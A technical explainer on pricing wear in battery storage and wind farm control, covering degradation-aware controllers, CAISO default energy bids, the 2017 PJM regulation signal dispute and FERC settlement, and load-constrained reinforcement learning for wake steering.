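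Income is also uneven. According to the same S&P report, two-hour batteries in Texas and Australia earned nearly half their revenue on the best 10% of days. A one-week average could therefore jump after a price spike and be too low the rest of the time. Kumtepeli and colleagues tried averaging periods from a week to a year and found that longer ones did slightly better. The multiplier they calculated from weekly income and ageing averaged about 5.7 instead of 6, which they attribute to outliers. They add that a controller may most need to anticipate these unusual weeks.

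### Working backwards from a worn-out battery

Holtorf and Shin calculate the wear charge before the battery goes into use. Their method, published in March 2026, is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a series of decisions by starting with the last one and working backwards. At each point, it calculates the battery's value, meaning the income the owner can still expect from it.

Working backwards through time would be very slow, because a battery that makes a decision every hour makes thousands of them over its life. The date of the last decision also depends on how hard the controller runs the battery. Holtorf and Shin therefore work backwards through the battery's health, which always declines:

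1. They start just above 80% health, where the battery is about to reach the end of its life, and count any income after the next decision as zero.
2. For a range of states of charge and 1,138 combinations of prices and grid conditions, they find the decision with the best total of immediate income and remaining battery value.
3. They record that total and how quickly it changes with the battery's health.
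4. They move up to a slightly healthier battery, use the recorded values as the value of the future, and repeat until they reach 100% health.

The rate of change from the third step acts as the price of wear. If one more point of health would add $300 to the battery's expected future income, a decision that uses up a point is worthwhile only if it brings in at least $300 of extra value. The price can vary with the battery's age and how fully it is charged.

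Holtorf and Shin needed only 100 levels of battery health to cover a life of more than 12,000 hourly decisions. The calculation took about eight hours on a 96-core computer, while simulating a single life took over a day. Once the battery is in use, the controller plans one hour ahead and adds the stored value of the battery at the end of that hour. Each decision took 1.6 seconds on average, even with a detailed physical model of how the battery ages.

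The researchers tested the method on a simulated lithium iron phosphate battery that earned money by helping stabilise the French grid's frequency. They calculated the battery's value from 2021 data and tested the controller on data from 2022 onwards. They compared it with two controllers that used the same battery model and the same one-hour horizon but charged a fixed price for lost capacity. One of these also had to return the battery to half charge at the end of every hour, so that it would not sell all its energy for a short-term gain.

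| Comparison controller | Extra income with simulated market conditions | Extra income with historical data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wear price | over 50% | over 25% |
| Fixed wear price, half charge every hour | over 25% | over 10% |

The researchers tried a wide range of fixed prices, so a badly chosen price doesn't explain the gains. But better pricing of wear may account for only part of them, because the new controller also places a value on the energy left in the battery. One of the fixed-price controllers ignores that value and the other replaces it with a rigid rule, so the tests can't show how much of the gains comes from pricing wear better and how much comes from valuing stored energy.

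The simulated battery also had an unusually short life. Under the new controller it reached 80% health after just over 500 days, so interest would have had little effect on the best charge for lost life. The planning and the test used the same ageing model, which includes only the growth of the film on the electrode and assumes the cell stays at 25 °C. As in Kumtepeli and colleagues' study, the battery is treated as worth nothing once it reaches 80% health. If the owner could replace it, the old battery's value at that point would be the income from the next battery minus the cost of buying it.

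Holtorf and Shin argue that ordinary RL would struggle with this problem. A decision brings in money within minutes or hours, but the income lost to ageing appears months or years later. To learn the connection by trial and error, an agent has to run the battery to the end of its life many times. Their simulation moves in ten-second steps, so one battery life of 12,000 hours takes more than four million steps. They say the calculations meant to improve the agent's behaviour also become unstable over such long runs.

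They did not train an agent for comparison, but even a delay of less than a day seems to have hampered the agent that Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues tested. Calculating the price of wear in advance would shorten the delay, because the agent could be charged as soon as it used up battery life. The designer would still need some other method to calculate that price.

### How California's grid operator sets a price

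The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the state's largest grid area and its wholesale electricity market. It needs to price wear on batteries it doesn't own. Battery capacity in its area grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 16,531 MW in June 2026, according to CAISO's *Straw Proposal on Default Energy Bids, Uplift, and State-of-Charge Management Topic Groups* (2026).

Battery owners normally choose the prices at which they offer to charge and discharge, so they can include any amount for wear. But when a power line is congested, only a few plants may be able to supply an area, and their owners could demand very high prices. CAISO then lowers a high bid to the plant's default energy bid, which is an estimate of its costs, or to a competitive market price if that is higher.

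The current default bid for discharging a battery is

1.1 × max(E/η + ρ, P)

where E is the average cost of the energy used to charge the battery (counted as zero if prices are negative), η is the share of that energy the battery returns, and ρ is the cost of cycling and other running costs. P is the price that the battery could get by waiting for a better hour. For a four-hour battery in the real-time market, it is the fourth-highest hourly price set the day before. The default bid for charging uses the same formula without ρ.

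Suppose a battery returns 85% of its energy and charges at $20 per MWh, so that each megawatt-hour sold costs $23.53. If P is $60, the default bid is $66 whether ρ is zero or $30. This makes sense because the battery wears about the same whether it sells now or later in the day. If P is $30, the cost of cycling can change the default bid, which is $33 when ρ is zero and $42 when ρ is $15.

Unless the owner negotiates a value for ρ, CAISO sets it to zero. CAISO's *2026 Variable Operations and Maintenance Cost Review* (2026) lists 61 batteries with negotiated values:

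| Evidence for the cost | Batteries | Average ($/MWh) | Median ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term service agreement | 39 | 17.87 | 14.74 |
| Power purchase agreement | 6 | 28.23 | 31.20 |
| Projected costs | 16 | 34.48 | 30.82 |
| All | 61 | 23.25 | 19.43 |

In August 2026, CAISO proposed $14.74, the median from the service agreements, as the default for batteries without a negotiated value. These agreements are multi-year contracts to maintain the equipment. CAISO prefers them as evidence because they come from the manufacturer and describe the work the price covers. The other documents don't show clearly which costs they include, and their medians are about twice as high.

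CAISO also considered a separate default for each of the four manufacturers, whose medians range from $14.74 to $28.05, but decided that it had too little data. CAISO rejected keeping the default at zero because owners would still have to negotiate individual values. The two organisations that commented on the proposed figure, the power company Vistra and an energy-storage group, supported it. According to CAISO, the proposal went before the governing body of the Western Energy Markets, which shares responsibility for the market rules, on 20 October.

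The default is a replacement price, because it covers cycling and cell augmentation (adding new cells to make up for lost capacity). It suits an owner with a service agreement, who knows in advance what maintaining the battery's capacity will cost. An owner who can't replace lost capacity might need to charge several times as much, or less if the battery earns little.

However, a grid operator has good reason not to base the default on lost future income. Income depends partly on how high the owner can push prices, so if CAISO used expected income to calculate ρ, an owner with more market power could justify a higher default bid, even though the bid exists to limit that power. Service contracts are also easier to check than forecasts of electricity prices ten years ahead.

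At a replacement price of $14.74, a battery that costs $200,000 per MWh of capacity would have to complete about 13,600 full cycles to pay for its replacement, which would take 37 years at one cycle a day. A battery that costs half as much would take about 19 years. The figure could therefore be reasonable for a cheap battery that lasts about two decades, but too low for a more expensive or shorter-lived one.

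The $14.74 default is also the same for every megawatt-hour, however deeply the battery discharges. For a $200,000 battery that ages according to Xu and colleagues' formula, the default would be too high for the shallowest cycles and far too low for deep ones. The error would be smaller for lithium iron phosphate batteries.

### What happens when the default bid is too low

If the default bid is too low, the market can make a battery sell at a loss. Take the battery whose energy costs $23.53 for each megawatt-hour sold, and suppose its true wear cost is $28, close to the highest median for any manufacturer. It needs at least $51.53 to cover both. With P at $30 and ρ at zero, its default bid is $33, so CAISO could make it discharge at $35 and leave the owner $16.53 short. If ρ is $14.74, the bid rises to $42, which would prevent that sale, but CAISO could still make the battery sell at $45,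 leaving the owner $6.53 short.

A low bid can also make a battery discharge too early. The real-time market schedules only 65 minutes ahead. If the default bid is $66 and the price reaches $70 at three in the afternoon, the battery may sell energy that would have sold for $150 in the evening. The owner loses $80 per megawatt-hour unless the battery can recharge in time. A lower bid for charging makes this worse, because the battery buys less energy and may have too little left for the evening.

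These losses occur only when CAISO lowers an owner's bid. At other times, the owner can protect the battery by asking for a higher price. A default that is too high would let owners with market power charge consumers more, so CAISO looks for defaults that are conservative but high enough that most owners won't need to negotiate.

In July 2026, CAISO proposed a new formula for the discharge bid in the day-ahead market:

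max(1.1ρ, 1.4P, 1.1G)

Here, G is the fuel cost of a gas plant that burns about 11 million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour. The formula leaves out the cost of the energy used to charge the battery. CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee argued in 2020 that the owner has already paid this cost by the time the battery sells in the real-time market. The committee also said that running costs, including the cost of cycling, always belong in a bid.

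Under the new formula, wear would almost never set the discharge bid. With ρ at $14.74, the wear term is $16.21. It would be the largest of the three terms only if gas cost less than about $1.33 per million Btu and P was below $11.58. At a gas price of $4, the gas term would be about $49.

Wear would instead affect the gap between the buying and selling bids. The proposed charging bid is the discharge bid minus ρ, so the two would always be $14.74 apart if the owner used the default ρ. In the current formula, the two bids are equal whenever P sets the price, which leaves no margin to pay for a cycle.

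The factor of 1.4 comes from CAISO's rules for hydroelectric plants with limited water. CAISO chose it so that, 95–99% of the time, the market would run such a plant for no more than four hours a day. It therefore works like a limit on daily use, although it takes the form of a price.

For the real-time market, CAISO proposed multiplying the whole discharge bid by another 1.4 until the hour that sets P, and by 1 from then on. An earlier draft allowed multipliers as low as 0.6, but several battery companies objected that this could make batteries discharge too early. CAISO's market monitor wanted to allow values below 1, because waiting is worth less once the evening peak has arrived. CAISO sided with the companies. It published a draft final proposal on 25 November, with comments due by 17 December, so the July formula may not be the one it adopts.

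CAISO is also considering a different kind of bid, in which the owner would state the value of ending a period with more or less energy in the battery than at the start. The market software could then schedule charging and discharging without treating energy left at the end of its short horizon as worthless. Holtorf and Shin's controller does something similar but also values the battery's remaining health. In CAISO's version, the owner would still have to account for wear through the running costs.

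## Batteries worn by a grid operator's signal

When a battery is used for energy trading, its owner decides how hard to run it and pays for the wear. In frequency regulation, the grid operator's controller decides from one second to the next how hard the battery runs, but the owner still pays for the wear.

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match almost exactly at every moment. When demand is higher, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its target (60 hertz in North America). Operators schedule power stations in advance using forecasts, then use regulation to correct the small errors that remain. *Energy Storage in PJM* (Lee, 2017) describes regulation at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM's software calculates the area control error, which is mainly the difference between the actual and scheduled power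 flows across PJM's borders, and sends out a signal to bring it back to zero.

Batteries suit this work because they can change their output almost instantly. A battery that has committed 2 MW receives a new instruction every two seconds, and may have to discharge at up to 2 MW when the signal is up and charge at up to 2 MW when it is down. *Degradation-Aware Participation of Battery Storage in Frequency Regulation Markets* (Gokhale and Bhela, 2026) reports that most batteries in PJM provide only frequency regulation, and that PJM's regulation prices nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and have risen since.

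### What the payment covers

PJM pays for the capacity a battery commits, the movement of the signal and the accuracy of the response. The formulas in PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 2* (2026) give this payment for each five minutes:

payment = MW × score × (capability price + mileage price × m) / 12

The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the battery followed the signal. Mileage is the total up-and-down movement of the signal, and m is the mileage in those five minutes divided by its recent average. Dividing by 12 converts hourly prices to five-minute ones.

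The payment for movement is lowest when the battery is heading into its deepest cycle, and deep cycles do the most damage per unit of energy. At a capability price of $30 and a mileage price of $5, a 2 MW battery with a score of 0.95 earns $5.54 when the signal moves as much as usual. If the signal jumps to full power and stays there, mileage falls to zero after the jump, and the battery earns $4.75 while its state of charge is changing fastest.

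### A signal that returned to zero

In 2011, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, ordered grid operators to pay for regulation according to performance. PJM split its signal in two the following year. A slow signal, RegA, went to plants such as steam turbines, and a fast one, RegD, went to batteries and other equipment that could follow it.

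PJM designed the fast signal to be energy neutral, so that a battery would take in about as much energy as it gave out over a short period. PJM's original target was five minutes, and the signal returned to neutral in under 15 minutes 95% of the time. Owners therefore built batteries that could run at full power for only about 15 minutes. Lee reports that by August 2016, PJM's area had 46% of the power capacity of all grid-connected battery projects operating in the United States.

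Neutrality limited how far the signal from PJM's controller could fill or empty a battery, regardless of what the controller might have gained by charging or discharging for longer. But it was a weak guarantee for the owners. According to FERC's *Order on Contested Settlement* (2020), neutrality did not appear in PJM's tariff, which sets the market's binding terms, and FERC did not require it.

The constraint also interfered with the controller's purpose. After batteries discharged to cover a shortage, the signal soon made them recharge, even if the shortage continued. PJM said hundreds of megawatts of fast equipment sometimes worked against its efforts to correct the error. Dispatchers had to override the signal by hand.

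PJM responded first by buying less from batteries. In December 2015, it lowered the cap on the fast signal's share of regulation from 62% to 40%, and to 26.2% in certain morning and evening hours. Then, on 9 January 2017, it replaced the 15-minute rule with conditional neutrality over 30 minutes. Reducing the control error now came first, and the signal returned batteries to neutral only when grid conditions allowed. PJM's presentation *Conditional Neutrality* (2016) explains that the controller would stop returning energy to neutral whenever the error was large.

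### The storage owners' complaints

The Energy Storage Association, a trade group, complained to FERC on 13 April 2017 about both the caps and the new signal. Two developers, Renewable Energy Systems Americas (RES) and Invenergy, filed a complaint about the signal the next day. Both complaints asked FERC to restore the old signal.

Indicated Energy Storage Operators (2017), a joint statement by four companies and the association, describes the signal staying in one direction for up to an hour almost every day. Most of these runs were downward, so the batteries had to keep charging. PJM did not dispute the direction. According to Lee, PJM explained that a power shortage is more dangerous than a surplus, so dispatchers deliberately biased the signal downward. PJM also had separate reserves for sudden shortages but relied on regulation as its first defence against a surplus.

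A 15-minute battery can't follow such a run. If it starts half full and charges at full power, it is full after seven and a half minutes. For the rest of the hour it can't follow the signal, and it stays at full charge, where lithium-ion cells age fastest. Strict 15-minute neutrality limited runs at full power to seven and a half minutes, because the signal then had to reverse for just as long.

The owners argued that PJM would never make thermal power stations run outside their design limits in this way. They suggested that PJM either buy more regulation, so it would not have to hold each battery at full power for so long, or create a separate product for cutting surplus generation for 30 to 50 minutes. PJM replied that the complainants wanted "revenue certainty" at the expense of changes the grid needed, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a legal news site.

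### Claims of damage and the available measurements

Most of the figures on damage come from the owners' own statements to FERC, while the performance figures come from PJM's records.

| Change after January 2017 | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operating temperature of Invenergy's batteries | 43% higher | Company affidavit |
| Life of Invenergy's batteries | up to 50% shorter | Company estimate |
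| Capacity that one EDF Renewable Energy project offered | 25% lower | Company affidavit |
| Net revenue of that project | 26.75% lower on average | Company affidavit |
| Performance of RES's equipment | about 11% lower | Complaint |
| Average score of all storage on the fast signal | 96% before, 93% after | PJM's scores |
| Area control error | closer to zero and less variable | PJM's records |

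None of these rows measures lost battery capacity. The estimate of a 50% shorter life is based on the 43% rise in temperature, which is hard to interpret because a percentage rise depends on the temperature scale. From a starting point of 25 °C, a 43% rise would be 11 °C if Invenergy calculated it in Celsius, but 18 °C if it used Fahrenheit.

Faster ageing is plausible, though. A battery that charges fully in 15 minutes carries a very high current, which produces a lot of heat if sustained. Lee writes that the longer runs pushed more energy through the batteries, and that owners had to accept higher temperatures or offer less capacity. In the formulas that Butt and Li use for a modern cell, a temperature rise of ten degrees alone would shorten the life of an unused battery by about a third.

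PJM's scores show that batteries followed the new signal less well, but the comparison covers two dates only 19 days apart and provides little evidence about wear. A battery that stops charging because it is full gets a worse score but may also cycle less. The improvement in the control error supports PJM's case that the old signal had been hindering control of the grid.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, told FERC that Invenergy had given no evidence of physical or financial damage and hadn't shown it was unable to submit offers that covered its costs. By that reasoning, if wear had become more expensive, the owner could have asked for a higher price. But an owner has to set the price before knowing what the signal will be, and a battery offered at too high a price doesn't get selected.

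RES took the opposite view, that the evidence of degradation was uncontested.

### FERC's orders and the settlement

FERC issued two orders on 30 March 2018. In one, it rejected further changes PJM had proposed the previous October, including the removal of mileage from the payment formula, and held that the payment had to reflect the movement a battery actually provided. In the other, it partly upheld the storage association's complaint, because the parameters of the fast signal significantly affected the terms of service and belonged in the tariff. PJM had put them in its manuals, which it could change without FERC's approval.

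FERC never decided whether the new signal had damaged batteries. It told its staff to hold a technical conference on the remaining questions and, according to the law blog Inside Energy & Environment, to request data from both sides beforehand. In May 2018, PJM and the complainants asked FERC to postpone the conference so they could negotiate. They filed a settlement in April 2019, and FERC approved it on 26 March 2020 because it found that the settlement's benefits outweighed the cost and uncertainty of more litigation.

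The settlement ran for 42 months and covered short-duration batteries that had been operating before the 2017 change. The batteries had to keep following the 30-minute signal. In return, PJM accepted their zero-price offers automatically and paid them according to the higher of their current score and their average score from before the change. The owners gave up the right to object that a future single signal wasn't neutral. PJM estimated that the settlement would cost electricity suppliers about $8 million in total, or 0.0046% of PJM's billings.

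The payments made up for lower scores and did not depend on how much life a battery lost, but they also let owners reduce wear. PJM suspended a battery from the settlement only if its average score over 100 hours fell at least 7% below a baseline from 2018. For example, a battery that scored 96% before the change and had a baseline of 93% would earn the same at any score between about 87% and 96%, so its owner could skip some of the most damaging movements without losing pay.

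### Separate markets for up and down

Lee suggested in 2017 that PJM buy upward and downward regulation separately, as California does. An owner whose battery is nearly full could then offer only to discharge, and the operator would no longer need to balance charging and discharging in the signal.

PJM has since adopted this idea in two phases, after FERC approved the reform in June 2024. On 1 October 2025, it replaced the slow and fast signals with one signal for all equipment. It also dropped accuracy and delay from the score, leaving only precision (Olaleye, 2025, *Regulation Redesign Phase 1 Production Update*). The second phase splits the product into regulation up and regulation down, each with its own offers, scores and prices. *Reliability Assessment of Regulating Reserve Product Bifurcation in PJM* (Bhattacharjee, Benner and colleagues, 2026) gave October 2026 as the planned start,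 but PJM later moved it to 1 December 2026 with FERC's approval.

Owners will make separate offers for each half-hour. This gives them more control over wear than they had in 2017, but they will also have to manage the battery's charge, which the neutral signal used to do for them.

### When to stop following the signal

An owner can also protect a battery by following only part of the signal. In *Optimal Regulation Response of Batteries Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms* (2017), published in the same spring as the complaints, Xu, Shi and colleagues warn that a controller that simply follows the signal could destroy a battery within months, though they give no field data for this. Most commercial controllers at the time kept the state of charge within fixed limits, which did not account for the cost of missing an instruction.

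Their rule compares that cost with the cost of wear. If a battery makes a cycle slightly deeper, it avoids a penalty for the extra energy but uses up more of its life. Because the damage grows faster than the depth, each further step costs more wear than the last, while the penalty per megawatt-hour stays the same. The battery should stop at the depth u where the two are equal:

R × Φ′(u) = η_d π + θ/η_c

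R is the replacement cost per megawatt-hour of capacity, and Φ′(u) is the rate at which the life used by a cycle grows with the cycle's depth. θ is the penalty for each megawatt-hour the battery fails to take in, and π is the penalty for each one it fails to deliver. Both penalties appear because a battery that skips part of a full cycle misses some charging and some discharging. η_c and η_d are the charging and discharging efficiencies.

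For a battery that costs $200,000 per MWh and follows the ageing formula for nickel manganese cobalt cells, the rule gives these results without losses:

| Penalty in each direction ($/MWh) | Depth at which the battery stops |
|---|---|
| 25 | 25% |
| 50 | 48% |
| over 106 | it never stops |

Rainflow counting normally requires the whole history of the charge, but this controller only has to store the highest and lowest state of charge so far. If the gap between them is limited to 48 percentage points, a battery that has ranged from 40% to 70% may rise to 88% or fall to 22%. Once the battery reaches 88%, the controller ignores any further instruction to charge. When the signal tells the battery to discharge again, the controller follows it exactly until the charge is back at 40%. The controller needs no forecast and can respond within seconds.

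Xu and colleagues proved that, however long the battery runs, this rule costs at most a fixed amount more than the best plan made with the whole signal known in advance. The extra cost is zero when the two sides of the penalty, after losses, are equal. It stays limited because a battery has to charge before it can discharge again, so nearly all its movements eventually form full cycles, and the rule picks the best depth for those. Only the few unfinished cycles can have the wrong depth. The proof assumes that prices are constant and that the owner has already decided how much capacity to commit.

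### The objection from PJM's rules

Gokhale and Bhela object that the earlier work treats PJM's penalty as only a charge for missing energy. PJM pays a battery nothing for any five-minute interval in which its score falls below 0.25, and disqualifies a battery whose score stays low. The earlier work also assumes that the signal is energy neutral, which PJM no longer promises. Under that assumption, the amount an owner should commit doesn't depend on how full the battery is.

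The loss of pay is the smaller problem. Under the present score, a battery that ignores a signal for 42% of its committed power, the average for upward instructions in 2023, still scores 0.58 and receives 58% of the payment. If it ignores a signal for full power, it scores zero and would earn nothing even without the cut-off. The cut-off therefore costs an owner at most a quarter of the full payment for an interval.

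A disqualified battery would lose its owner all its regulation income. To stay qualified in Gokhale and Bhela's model, a battery must keep an average score of at least 0.75 over the preceding 100 hours in each direction. An otherwise perfect battery could score zero for a quarter of that time, so occasional refusals are safe. But if a signal without neutrality leaves the battery at the edge of its permitted range day after day, the threshold rule could let the average fall below 0.75, because nothing in the rule brings the charge back to the middle.

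### Recentring the battery at little cost

Gokhale and Bhela's own method keeps the battery near half charge so that it can nearly always follow instructions. They simulated a 2 MW battery with 4 MWh of storage using PJM's fast signal and prices from 2023.

The owner can influence the battery's charge through the bid and the basepoint. The bid is the share of the battery's power committed to regulation, which the owner must choose 35 minutes before each half-hour begins. The basepoint is the steady rate of charging or discharging around which the signal moves the battery, and the owner can change it every five minutes. If the battery is too full, the owner can set a basepoint that discharges it slowly while it keeps following the signal.

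If the owner bids all the battery's power, none is left to correct drift in its charge. Bidding 99% leaves only 20 kW, but over a day that can move 0.48 MWh, or 12% of the battery's capacity, enough to counter much of a slow drift. The adaptive bids leave more power free by falling whenever the battery is likely to start the next half-hour far from half charge.

The second method allows a basepoint larger than the power left over after the bid. Suppose a battery has bid all its power and its basepoint is a discharge at 20% of full power. If the signal adds another 50%, the battery delivers 70% and gets a perfect score. If the signal adds 90%, the total is 110%, but the battery can deliver only 100%, so its score falls to 0.9. The signal is rarely that strong, so the basepoint usually doesn't lower the score.

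The last column below subtracts wear at a replacement cost of $200,000 per MWh, or $800,000 for this battery.

| Bid | Tracking | Revenue per year ($ thousand) | Life (years) | Revenue minus wear ($ thousand per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | as close as possible | 703 | 2.83 | 420 |
| 99% | as close as possible | 698 | 3.34 | 458 |
| 50% | as close as possible | 353 | 5.73 | 213 |
| Adaptive, up to 99% | as close as possible | 687 | 3.70 | 471 |
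| 100% | slightly imperfect | 703 | 3.59 | 480 |
| 99% | slightly imperfect | 696 | 3.67 | 478 |

Compared with bidding everything, adaptive bids made the battery last 31% longer and reduced revenue by 2.2%. More than half of the added life came from holding back the first 1%. Slightly imperfect tracking made the battery last 27% longer at a full bid and 10% longer at a 99% bid, and changed revenue by at most 0.2%. Combining the two methods added little, because the basepoint had already prevented the swings that adaptive bids guard against.

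Gokhale and Bhela also tried following only 70–90% of the signal whenever it pushed the charge well away from the middle. This helped the battery nearly as much as the larger basepoint but cost more revenue, because it lowered the score every time this happened, rather than only when the signal was strong.

The battery lives in the table count only cycle ageing. Calendar ageing would shorten all of them, although the recentred batteries would benefit from spending less time very full. The simulated battery stores two hours of energy at full power, eight times as much as the batteries in the 2017 dispute. The same signal makes the charge of a 15-minute battery swing up to eight times as far, so a life of almost three years here doesn't contradict the earlier warning of a life of months. The 2023 signal still had conditional neutrality, and the single signal that replaced it may drift further,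 which would make recentring more valuable but harder.

### Paying for perfect accuracy

With the larger basepoint, the battery's average scores were still at least 0.996. Owners paid in proportion to the score can therefore protect their batteries and lose little of the payment, as long as their controllers take wear into account. In these simulations, a controller that maximised only the score would give up between 9% and 21% of the battery's life for the last 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

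Maximising revenue does almost as little to limit battery wear. At a full bid, the two ways of tracking the signal earned within $100 a year of each other, but one wore out the battery nine months sooner. The controller's objective reflects this difference in battery life only if the owner includes wear in it. If PJM paid only for near-perfect responses, even an owner who priced wear correctly would have to choose between the payment and the battery's life.

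But PJM has a reason to value that accuracy. The battery falls short only when the signal is close to full power, which is when the grid needs regulation most. Batteries that follow the same signal will also tend to be too full or too empty at the same time, so they may fall short together. Gokhale and Bhela simulated a single battery and did not estimate the effect on the control error. If the shortfalls mattered, PJM could buy more regulation to cover them, as the storage companies proposed in 2017. Electricity suppliers would then pay some of the cost of making batteries last longer.

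## Wind farms that gain power and fatigue

On a wind farm, how one turbine runs affects the wear on its neighbours. Each turbine takes energy from the wind and leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. A turbine in that wake produces less power and bears a higher fatigue load. Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues (2025), in *WFCRL*, a set of simulated wind farms for testing learned controllers, put the lost power at 10–20% in large offshore farms. They say wakes raise the fatigue load on the turbines behind by 5–15%.

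On most farms, each turbine faces straight into the wind, which maximises its own output. Wake steering turns an upstream turbine up to about 30 degrees to one side. The rotor then pushes the air sideways as well as slowing it, so the wake misses some or all of the next turbine. The turned turbine loses some power, but the ones behind it can gain more than it loses.

Su, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control*, tested wake steering on a row of three model turbines in a wind tunnel in Milan. They trained a controller on records from earlier tests, then rotated the row on a turntable to reproduce five days of real changes in wind direction in 90 minutes. The controller raised the row's power by about 10%. In some wind directions, the turbines at the back more than doubled their output.

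### Where the extra load falls

When wind meets a rotor at an angle, the force on each blade rises and falls as it turns. Wind is also usually stronger near the top of the rotor, which has a similar effect. Turning the turbine can add to this variation or cancel part of it, depending on the direction. *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the direction of the turn determined whether blade loads rose or fell.

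A wake's effect on a downstream turbine depends on how much of the rotor it covers. *Inter-turbine spacing and flow unsteadiness effects on wake-induced blade dynamics* (2026), a small-scale experiment, found that full immersion in a wake reduced both the average load and its fluctuations. The main drawback was lost power. The fluctuations were strongest when the wake covered only part of the rotor. Each blade then passes from fast air into slow air and back on every turn. At 12 turns a minute, this happens about 17,000 times a day.

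This is a problem for wake steering, because pushing a wake halfway off the next turbine recovers some power but makes the blades pass through the wake's edge. The experiment also seems to conflict with the 5–15% rise in fatigue load that Bizon Monroc and colleagues report. Changes in wind direction on a real farm may partly explain the difference, because they mean a turbine behind another spends much of its time only partly in the wake.

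Steering also wears the yaw drive, the motors and gears that turn the top of the turbine. *SCaLE* (Bhuyan, Mukherjee and Wierman, 2026) presents a general control method and names wind farms as one possible use. To discourage rapid changes, the method penalises each movement in proportion to the square of its size, so one turn of 10 degrees incurs ten times the total penalty of ten turns of 1 degree. The gears travel equally far in both cases, but the ten small turns require the motors to start ten times instead of once.

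Bizon Monroc and colleagues instead limit each turbine to yawing no more than 10% of the time. At a quarter of a degree per second, a turbine can still turn 2,160 degrees a day, or six full circles.

### What a 10% rise in load means

Engineers usually report fatigue loads as a damage-equivalent load (DEL), the constant load amplitude that would do the same fatigue damage as the varying loads recorded. They sort the record into cycles by rainflow counting, add up the damage with the Palmgren–Miner rule and convert the total back into a load:

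DEL = (Σ nᵢsᵢᵐ / N)^(1/m)

where nᵢ is the number of cycles of size sᵢ, N is a fixed number of reference cycles, often one per second, and m is the material's fatigue exponent, written as k in the S–N curve.

Suppose a part goes through 100 swings of 10 units and one swing of 40 units in ten minutes, and N is 600. The DEL is 8.8 if m is 4 and 21.1 if m is 10. With the higher m, the single large swing causes almost all the damage. DELs are therefore comparable only if they use the same m and N.

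Damage grows with the m-th power of the DEL, where m is typically about 4 for steel and about 10 for the composites in blades. The last two columns show how long a blade with a normal life of 20 years would last.

| Rise in DEL | Damage to steel (m = 4) | Damage to a blade (m = 10) | Blade life at the higher load all the time (years) | Blade life at the higher load a tenth of the time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
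| 10% | 1.46 times | 2.6 times | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 2.1 times | 6.2 times | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| 30% | 2.9 times | 13.8 times | 1.5 | 8.8 |

The last column is closer to how a farm would use steering, which helps only when the wind blows roughly along a row of turbines. It assumes the hours with such wind normally cause a tenth of the blade's damage.

### Learning agents with a load allowance

Åstrand and colleagues trained agents to steer wakes without raising blade loads by more than a set amount. They simulated three turbines in a row, with the wind blowing straight along it, and gave each turbine its own agent. Every ten seconds, each agent received the farm's average wind speed and direction and its own turbine's angle, then chose how to turn the turbine. The agents shared one reward:

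reward = farm power / ordinary farm power − 1 − excess load

Ordinary power is the farm's output when every turbine faces the wind. Excess load is how far the rise in blade-root damage-equivalent load (DEL) exceeds an allowance, which was 10%, 20% or 30% in three versions. A fourth version had no load limit.

The agents needed a load estimate at every step, so the researchers used a small neural network trained on detailed simulations of a 2.3-megawatt turbine. Its inputs are the turbine's angle and, for each of four sectors of the rotor, the average wind speed and turbulence over the past ten minutes. The estimate can therefore reflect a wake that covers only one side of the rotor.

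The researchers then tested one set of agents for each allowance in 50 minutes of turbulence that was not in the training data.

| Allowed rise in DEL | Power | Blade loads |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Highest | Rose on the second turbine, fell on the first |
| 30% | Lower than with no limit | Rose less than with no limit |
| 20% | Lower than at 30% | Rose less than with no limit |
| 10% | Higher than at 20% | Hovered around the limit and sometimes exceeded it |

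All four versions produced more power than ordinary control. Åstrand and colleagues plot power and loads over time but give no average gains in the text, so readers can rank the allowances but can't tell how much power an extra 10% of load adds. The ranking is also tentative, because they tested each allowance only once.

The agents with the 10% allowance could exceed it because only a penalty in the reward enforces it. Åstrand and colleagues attribute the breach to the unfamiliar turbulence, and note that these agents had also kept incurring the penalty for longer in training.

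The reward does not penalise load increases below the allowance. An agent with a 30% allowance will therefore use all of it for even a tiny gain in power, although a 30% load increase makes the blade wear almost 14 times as fast.

The limit also applies only to the most heavily loaded turbine. Suppose three turbines normally have DELs of 100, 80 and 70. With a 10% allowance, all three may go up to 110. The third turbine's DEL could then rise by 57%, which would cause about 92 times the damage to a composite blade. This may be acceptable if the owner will scrap the whole farm when its worst turbine wears out, because the third turbine would otherwise be scrapped before it wore out.

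The reward includes no penalty for turning the turbines. Åstrand and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-minute averages may also hide the effects of turning back and forth. An agent could therefore wear out the yaw drives without losing any reward. The researchers suggest checking the trained agents with rainflow counting, which would show the loads from rapid turning but not the wear on the drives.

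An allowance is worth using only if the extra power earns more than the added wear costs. Suppose the three turbines earn €2.4 million a year, and steering raises their power by 10% for a tenth of the year, which brings in an extra €24,000. A set of blades costs €1 million and normally lasts 20 years, so it loses €50,000 of its value a year. If one turbine bears the extra load during those hours, its blades lose a further €8,000 a year when the load rises by 10%, €26,000 when it rises by 20% and €64,000 when it rises by 30%. Steering would therefore lose money when the load rises by 20% or 30%, even though the farm would produce more power.

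If the blades would normally last 50 years and the farm closes after 20, even the 30% rise costs the owner nothing, because the blades would still last about 22 years.

### Penalties that only approximate fatigue

Bizon Monroc and colleagues also subtract a load penalty from power in the reward, but their penalty does not measure fatigue. Their benchmark uses two simulators. FLORIS calculates average wakes almost instantly, while FAST.Farm follows the wakes as they move and calculates how much each blade bends.

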